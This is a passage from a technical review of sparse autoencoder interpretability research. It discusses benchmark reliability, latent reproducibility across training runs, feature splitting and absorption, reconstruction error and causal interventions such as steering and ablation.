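Invented features can also be used to test the scores themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data and built a perfect one from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. A good measure should rank the 35 in roughly the order of their true quality and put the perfect one at the top.

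Classification accuracy with a few latents was a reasonably good indicator of how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. On tasks that combined several features, the rank correlation between the two was as high as 0.87. But accuracy approached its maximum well before the directions were correct. With 16 latents per task, almost every autoencoder identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average match between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Classification can therefore help to rank trained autoencoders, but a high score doesn't guarantee accurate directions, which helps to reconcile this result with the frozen decoders' high scores.

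Other measures failed, including spurious correlation removal. This test trains a classifier on examples where two concepts always occur together, then removes the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much the bias falls. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin removed 500 latents instead of 10, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. On Gemma 2 2B, the score with 500 latents removed also fell as training progressed.

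Even the better measures did not reliably separate similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. On many of the tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of runs. Small reported improvements from a single run may therefore be noise. The synthetic check can't be used on interpretability ratings, because invented features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

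### Attempts to measure monosemanticity directly

Most of these scores measure something that should accompany monosemanticity, such as a good description or an accurate classifier. Some researchers have tried to measure monosemanticity more directly.

Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Minegishi and colleagues that uses words with several meanings. If different latents respond to "bank" beside a river and "bank" on a high street, the dictionary distinguishes the two senses. If one latent responds to both, it may represent the word form, so this result is a clear failure only if no other latent separates the senses. Passing the test shows that the dictionary can use context for those words, but it is little evidence about latents for grammar, style or anything else besides word meaning.

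Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score that needs no labels. They assume that inputs which activate a monosemantic latent also have other things in common. For two images that activate the latent, they divide the number of latents active on both by the number active on either. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and another activates "wings", "beak" and "sky", the result is 2/4, or 0.5. The latent's score is the average over many such pairs.

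An older score measures how similar images are in a separate pretrained model, so it depends on the choice of model. In CLIP, a model of images and text, two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52, so every latent looks coherent. In DINOv3, an image model, the average is 0.07. With DINOv3, the old and new scores mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations.

The new score depends on the autoencoder's other latents instead of an outside model. If those latents each mix several concepts, their overlap may mean little. The score also favours concepts that always appear in the same surroundings. A latent that responds only to the colour red would score badly, because red things have little else in common. A low score is thus a reason to look at a latent more closely, but it doesn't prove that the latent is polysemantic. Filus and Pokuciński tested only image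 models, so it is unclear how well the score would work on text.

Even a reliable score for each latent leaves open how to judge a whole dictionary. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), Zhang and Wang argue that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", meaning basic parts in which one can express an explanation. They derive five requirements:

- No two latents represent the same concept.
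- The latents cover all the relevant concepts.
- Each latent represents one concept.
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on each input.

Zhang and Wang's main practical point is that most evaluations give every latent equal weight, even though latents differ greatly in how much they contribute. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. Suppose 990 of 1,000 latents are monosemantic and the other ten, which mix several features, have a combined dominance of 30%. An unweighted average would rate the dictionary 99% monosemantic, although almost a third of a typical explanation would depend on the ten mixed latents.

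Across the autoencoders studied, the ten most frequently active latents had a median combined dominance of 7.8%, and in some autoencoders it exceeded 30%. The most dominant latents were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. In GPT-2 Small, dominance increased with sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. Making an autoencoder sparser may therefore concentrate activation in a few broad latents instead of breaking it into finer concepts.

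A dictionary that fails one of the five requirements is a poor basis for explanations, at least for the concepts someone cares about. One that passes them all could still be a description that the network doesn't use, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that meeting the requirements doesn't establish a causal role. Whether a latent represents "one concept" also depends on how finely one divides concepts, and the same problem affected Cammarata's estimates for neurons.

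Among thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by chance. Enkhbayar's *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but carry no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. A classifier receives both sets, and a latent counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's weight by some margin.

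The method selects a latent if it beats its copy by a set margin, and it estimates the number of false discoveries by counting the copies that beat their originals by the same margin. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative, and aimed for at most 10% false discoveries on average. The method selected 129 latents. The estimated share of false discoveries is one plus the number of winning copies, divided by the number of latents selected. To meet the target, at most 11 copies could have won by the margin, which gives (1 + 11)/129, or about 9%.

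Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second half of this claim doesn't follow, because a latent that responds to French text or to actors' names may represent a genuine feature that is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The method can also miss a relevant latent if other latents carry the same information. The copies are generated as if activations roughly followed a bell curve, but activations are often exactly zero, so the 10% guarantee is only approximate. Selection is good evidence that a latent is associated with the label, but a selected latent could still mix sentiment with something else.

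## What happens when the autoencoder is retrained or resized

If a dictionary lists the variables that a network uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer should find most of the same directions. Researchers have tested this by changing the training data, the width, and the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. The dictionaries changed more than many of the researchers expected.

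### Two runs with different seeds

Comparing two dictionaries takes some care, because latents have no fixed order and the same one could be number 12 in one run and number 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They compared the results in three steps:

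1. Pair each latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity between decoder directions. (A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.)
2. Pair the latents again, this time by their encoder rows.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

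Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is not especially strict, since it allows two directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees. Most latents had either a close match or nothing similar in the other dictionary.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight runs. Some of these "orphans" were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A latent with a good description may therefore not appear in a second run, and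 any single run misses some interpretable directions.

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their latents when the dictionary was wider or more latents could be active, and a larger fraction when training was longer. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction than TopK ones. Earlier studies of narrower L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of latents were shared, so the lower overlap is partly due to newer methods and larger dictionaries.

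In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on two different one-layer transformers. Directions in separately trained networks aren't comparable, so they correlated the latents' activations on the same text. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is good evidence that many latents reflect something in the text that both models learned, but we can learn little from a median about the latents with no counterpart.

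### What the unstable latents have in common

A latent that does not reappear could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream to find out which. Each had 16,384 latents and used 64 per token. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

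The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable, with relatively few in between.

The unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Div", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "so as to". GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents 88% of the time from their descriptions alone.

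The unstable directions were concentrated in a region with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, out of the layer's 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable directions. The main directions of this region in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that separate runs often find the same region but divide it into latents differently.

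The three directions at 120 degrees are ambiguous in this way once two of them can be active together. A synthetic test produced the same effect on a larger scale. Of 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, 80 had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane containing the 20 still matched across runs far better than chance.

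This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, but it may not be the main cause in GPT-2, where the region has at least 450 of 768 dimensions, far more than a plane's two. A random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the variance of a typical set of directions, so only agreement beyond that is informative.

The type of autoencoder also made a large difference on the same GPT-2 layer:

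| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 autoencoder was the most reproducible but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, though it used more latents per token. The share of unstable latents also varied between networks. It was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B but reached 47% in a layer of Pythia-160M at a width of 65,536.

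When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents reappeared across seeds. The latents could still get high interpretability ratings, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models. Retraining is therefore a useful check on a latent that looks meaningful, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

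Several runs can also produce a better dictionary than one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and trained the resulting autoencoder briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and scored about the same on standard benchmarks. During this final training, some latents moved towards directions that seldom reappear across runs, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. The drawback is that this method requires training many autoencoders to get one.

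### Whether more data helps

An autoencoder might learn different latents because it was trained on too little text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents on Gemma 2 2B that matched the reference.

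| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the latents have settled. Several other benchmark scores didn't improve steadily with more data.

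Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, the share of latents that have the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder, however weak the similarity. For BatchTopK, this was 67% at 5 million tokens, which may overstate the agreement between runs. In two of their three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs started from the same weights, some latents may match only because neither has moved far from its starting point.

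Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between these autoencoders could partly come from their starting weights.

When only the seed changes, training on more data makes more of the latents reproducible, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for GPT-2 autoencoders from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising slowly at the end, so a longer run is worthwhile, but it would probably not make all the latents reproducible.

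### How latents split as the dictionary grows

A wider autoencoder has room for more features, so its dictionary should differ from a narrower one's. Bricken and colleagues found that a wider autoencoder often replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting.

The researchers' main example was base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 512 latents, one responded to all base64 strings. With 4,096, three did so, each to a different kind. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode readable text, which puzzled the researchers until they noticed its strong response to "ICAgICAg", the base64 for six spaces. With 16,384 latents, many more responded to base64.

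These divisions matched differences in what the model predicted. In a base64 string, for example, more digits are unlikely to follow a token made of digits, because the tokenizer would have joined them. So the latent for digits contributed much less to predicting digits as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features that an unlimited dictionary would return, and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. If so, splitting is harmless and choosing the right width is not very important. They also noticed that latents at one width could merge as well as split at the next, which made the pattern more complicated than a tree. Merging is harder to explain if a small dictionary is just a coarser summary.

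### Feature absorption

Splitting can leave a general latent that looks intact but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with a task that has clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations on that word. They then trained a linear classifier for each letter and looked for latents that pointed in the same direction as the classifier.

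In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though a classifier detected the S and the model could output the letter. A different latent, which responded to variant spellings of "short", was active instead.

The "short" latent was also supplying the information about the letter. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the correct letter. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing the latent had little effect. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the general feature.

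Training for sparsity favors this arrangement for the same reason that it merges "punctuation" into "comma". If the parent feature, "starts with S", and its child, "short", have separate latents, the word "short" activates both. Once the child's latent includes the parent's direction, that latent alone can reconstruct the word. The parent's latent would then add the same direction a second time, so its encoder row develops a negative weight on "short" that keeps it inactive on that word.

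Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four invented features at right angles to each other. The parent was present on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%. The other two features were independent and were each present on 5%. Separate latents would give an L0 of 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40. If the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present, it is active on only 20% of inputs, and L0 falls to 0.35. Merging also lowers the L1 penalty. If both features have strength 1 and directions have length 1, an input with parent and child adds 2 to the penalty with separate latents but only √2, or about 1.41, with a merged one. The trained autoencoder learned the merged solution. When all four features were independent, it recovered them perfectly.

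To measure absorption in language models, they counted words that the classifier got right, the relevant latents missed and some other latent explained. That other latent had to point partly in the classifier's direction and have a much larger effect than any other latent. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is only weakly active. They still found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries.

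Ordinary splitting is much easier to work with than absorption. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into a latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a researcher can recover the general concept by checking whether either is active. After absorption, the missing cases are spread over latents for individual words, and the general latent's strongest examples would not reveal them. This matters most to someone using a latent to monitor a model for bias or deception, because the latent could miss the cases that have their own specialised latents.

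Absorption is probably not the main reason that runs with different random seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training makes absorption worse but makes separate runs more alike.

### Whether there is a canonical set of units

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture suggests that continuing to enlarge the dictionary could solve these problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could lead to what they call canonical units, a set that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided into others).

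Stitching tests whether an autoencoder's dictionary is complete by moving latents between autoencoders of different widths. If adding a latent from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improves the reconstruction, the latent is called novel, because it supplies information the smaller one lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent is called a reconstruction latent. The smaller autoencoder already represented its information, so the reconstruction now includes that information twice. A reconstruction latent can instead replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

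"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper classifies a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller autoencoder is below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 were novel. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest latent in the smallest autoencoder was only about 0.3. The smallest autoencoder also made unusually large errors on tokens where this latent was active.

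Small dictionaries therefore leave some features out entirely and describe others too broadly. The error was still falling at the largest width tested, so even 98,304 latents were apparently too few for one layer of a small model. This result doesn't rule out that a large enough dictionary could be complete.

Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one and seemed to combine them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can use one for each, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, it can use one for each combination, so only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue". Unlike absorption, this doesn't need a hierarchy, because colour and shape can be independent.

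To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder used about four of its 2,304 latents to describe each of the 49,152 directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The meta-autoencoder's latents resembled those of an ordinary autoencoder of similar width. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

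The decompositions are clearly meaningful, but they are weaker evidence than stitching. The shared parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Related latents may also have overlapping directions because, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested, a network gives similar directions to features with similar effects on its output. GPT-2 might use a single variable for Einstein whose direction overlaps with those for science and Germany.

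Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features. They recommended trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist, and acknowledged that they had studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

### Latents that persist

Peng and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 2026. Their recovery principle implies that a small dictionary should find the most common features and that larger ones should keep them. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, by training TopK autoencoders with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 90 million texts.

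At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% of those for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. A match again meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, with each latent used only once. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Latents that were active more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

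Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries, plus many more narrow ones. In clustering, by contrast, every cluster shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

They then trained autoencoders of width 16,384 on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% of the PCA directions. Some of the collections shared texts, which probably raised the higher figures. PCA is also a weak baseline here, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate among themselves when the data changes slightly. Still, 26% is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7.

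The most surprising prediction was that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchies of word prefixes, cities and species. At every level of all three hierarchies, average performance was best at one of the two largest widths. For words starting with "a", they followed the latent that best detected the letter. The table shows what share of the words with each two-letter prefix activated it.

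| Width | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the missing words activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", whose directions each contained some of the direction for "a". Chanin and colleagues had found the same pattern with "short". At a width of 131,072, the autoencoder had both the general latent and the specific ones, and their directions hardly overlapped.

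However, the autoencoders also differed in how many latents they used per text, with 32 in the smallest and 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. The general latent had apparently been missing because too few latents could be active, and extra width may have had little to do with its return. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an L0 below the true value makes latents mix features. The result also makes absorption look more avoidable than it did in 2024, at least in these models.

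### Whether the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a small dictionary survives in a larger one, while Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger dictionary was missing from a smaller one. Both fractions can be high at once. About 3,000 of the 4,096 Gemini directions persisted, but they would make up only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. We can therefore infer little from persistence at small widths about the many rarer latents that make large dictionaries attractive.

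The results for different random seeds fit this explanation. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in wider dictionaries, and on GPT-2 the stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones. Common features seem fairly reproducible and rare ones do not, roughly as the theory of recovery predicts.

Both studies that compared the two matching rules found that pairing each latent with a different partner gives almost the same result as letting it match any latent. Requiring the encoder rows to match as well as the decoder directions could matter more. In the residual stream of Pythia-160M, at the width Paulo and Belrose used, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Any two runs must therefore share at least 54% of their latents on average, compared with 42% in Paulo and Belrose's study. But Paulo and Belrose also used a different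 part of the model and more training data, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers are still working out which rule for matching latents is best. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents by their activations instead of their directions, in a very small model trained on children's stories. With five seeds, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty to its main result as the choice of documents. Small differences between studies that use two or three seeds may therefore reflect little more than the choice of seeds.

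The results on sparsity are harder to reconcile. Allowing more active latents restored the general latents in Peng and colleagues' embedding models, but on GPT-2 and Pythia it made separate runs agree less. This may be because separate runs can learn the same wrong latents. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible on GPT-2, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in that type too. Merging "starts with S" into "short" lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so several runs could easily learn the same merged latent. Although a latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a unit of the network, reproducibility doesn't rule out a mixture.

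Differences between the models may also explain part of the disagreement. An embedding model produces one vector to summarise a text, whereas a language model's residual stream also carries information about spelling, position and the next token. GPT-2's unstable latents were concentrated in spelling. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. To settle the question, that test would have to vary the number of active latents separately from the width and repeat each combination with several seeds.

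## What the reconstruction misses and what changing a feature does

A latent can reappear in every training run and still explain little about how the network works. The dictionary may omit features the network uses, or include directions it doesn't use. Researchers look for omitted features in the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and check for unused directions by changing latents and observing how the network's output changes.

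### How much is missing

In large models, the reconstruction leaves out a lot of the information in a layer. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with their reconstruction, the model's language-modeling loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. A dictionary had roughly an even chance of including a concept if the concept's frequency in the training text was one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. In a 2024 Anthropic update, Chris Olah guessed that Claude has at least 100 times as many features as the largest dictionary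 had found. The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops in them.

A combination of latents may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Explained variance can hide how much is missing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few dimensions take enormous values on a few tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. If this component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

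unexplained share of the total ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The gap between the two measures is much smaller in some public dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the first component is only about twice the reported unexplained share.

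### What the error contains

If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction f, the error contains f multiplied by the feature's strength. Projecting the activation vector onto f gives an estimate of that strength. So if the error consists of missing features, a linear function of the activation vector should predict it.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well reconstruction errors can be predicted from activation vectors, using public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from activation vectors to errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. A simpler linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the errors' squared length. They also ruled out the possibility that the map was only correcting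 reconstructions that were too short. If it were, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation vector, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if wider dictionaries pick up missing features. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about the same in middle layers at a fixed L0. If it stays the same in even larger dictionaries, adding latents will not remove it. A stronger encoder also barely reduced it.

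The nature of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These gaps are too small to show that the two parts are different in kind. But the nonlinear part did damage the model's predictions, about as much as its size would suggest.

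Some error will remain, but training can try to make it less harmful to the model's output. McDougall and colleagues finished training some of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders on a mixture of squared error and the end-to-end objective, which preserves the model's output probabilities.

### Features that need more than one direction

Part of the error may come from the form of the description. A dictionary rests on three assumptions about a network's features:

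- Each feature is a single number.
- A projection onto the feature's direction recovers that number, at least approximately.
- The activation vector is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its number.

Circular representations do not fit the first assumption well. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in Mistral and Llama models, where the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months of the year.

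If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius one, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. An autoencoder can still give each day its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly, as long as each latent's threshold is above 0.62, so that Tuesday's latent, for example, stays inactive on Monday. But a list of seven separate latents doesn't show that moving to the next day is the same rotation from any day. The reconstruction is also inaccurate between days. Midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday is 26 degrees from both, so both latents have an activation of 0.90, and the reconstruction has length 1.62 instead of 1.

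In the updates from Anthropic, Olah describes such features as a continuous family of one-dimensional features. Each point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, so a linear classifier for "Tuesday" still works, but no ray is more fundamental than its neighbours. A dictionary has only a finite number of rays to represent a continuous quantity, and two training runs could reasonably produce different ones. Olah also warns against keeping a clean-looking circle and discarding the smaller components as noise, since the model may need them to keep nearby points apart.

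### Features that don't add up to the activation vector

Even if every feature is one-dimensional and easy to read off, the third assumption can fail. For example, a plane in activation space might have one axis for an animal's size and another for its furriness. "Elephant" is then the direction (0.8, −0.6), which means large and not furry. One part of the network reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, another reads furriness to predict allergies, and a third reads size, for houses as well as animals.

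When the text mentions an elephant, the vector is (0.8, −0.6). The network reads three numbers from it: 1 for elephant, 0.8 for size and −0.6 for furriness. All three are features by any reasonable definition, but adding up their contributions gives (1.6, −1.2), twice the actual vector. Halving the three numbers would fix the sum, but they would no longer match what the network reads.

A researcher could keep only the animal features or only the attribute features, but with hundreds of animals and dozens of attributes, either choice makes some of the network look needlessly complicated. If the dictionary held only animals, the part of the network that uses size would seem to connect separately to every animal, and if it held only attributes, the part that stores facts about elephants would seem to depend on dozens of them.

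An "elephant" built entirely from attributes is arguably not a separate feature, because the network in this example couldn't distinguish an elephant from another animal with the same attributes. The attributes are a fair description of what the layer stores, but someone tracing the computation still needs the elephant direction if later neurons respond specifically to it. This thought experiment doesn't show how often real networks work this way, but it does give a reason to try methods like VPD, which look for components in the weights instead of the activations.

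### Changing one latent

An intervention tests whether the network uses a direction. The patching method from the Pythia experiments also works for a single latent. Researchers set its activation to a chosen value and leave the autoencoder's error in place, so any change in the output comes from the latent alone. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the latent's contribution. Steering usually sets the activation to a high value or adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction.

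The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. When Templeton and colleagues set it to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence of what the latent represents than a plausible description alone, because they had based their description on text that activates the latent, and it roughly predicted the effect on prompts where the latent was otherwise inactive.

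The experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on this direction when it discusses the bridge normally. Ten times the maximum is far outside the latent's normal range, and setting it that high could make the model discuss the bridge even if the model usually represents the bridge some other way.

A latent for errors in computer code passed a more demanding test, in which Templeton and colleagues both raised and lowered it. Raising it made the model produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the code were correct. The encoder never produces negative values, so this setting is also outside the normal range.

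A latent can steer the model towards a topic without being a good detector of it. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude rate how relevant several concepts were to 160,000 short passages. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. The latents that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not activate on most of the highly relevant passages. The brain-science latent, for example, missed a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue. Other latents activated on some of the passages these missed, so a concept may be spread over several latents even when one of them has a convincing label.

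### Why correlation is a poor guide to effect

Suppose two entries of an activation vector are always equal, and the network uses only the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved more generally, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, that without further assumptions, observing activations and outputs on ordinary text can't determine the effect of pushing the activations in a direction in which they never vary on that text.

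The network's gradient gives an estimate of how a small change to the activations affects the output. The estimate is the dot product of the change and the gradient, and computing the gradient takes one backward pass. Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with a linear fit of the output to a latent's activation, using GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer on tasks such as naming capitals or adding numbers.

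For ablations of single latents, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly 91–97% of the time, and the linear fit 17–35%. The fit scored below 50% partly because it looked only at the final token. It therefore predicted no effect for latents that were active only earlier in the text, and Guo and colleagues counted predictions of no effect as wrong. The fit also overestimated the effect of steering along a latent's direction at the final token. The gradient's estimate was typically only 3–5% as large, and small steering experiments agreed with the gradient.

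The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", chosen after the main analysis, illustrates the problem. Gemma 2 9B gives the answer "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent ranked first on an observational score barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The gradient can also misestimate the effect of strong steering. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half for most latents. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the maximum, so its result is weak evidence of what the latent does at ordinary strength.

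### One latent, different effects

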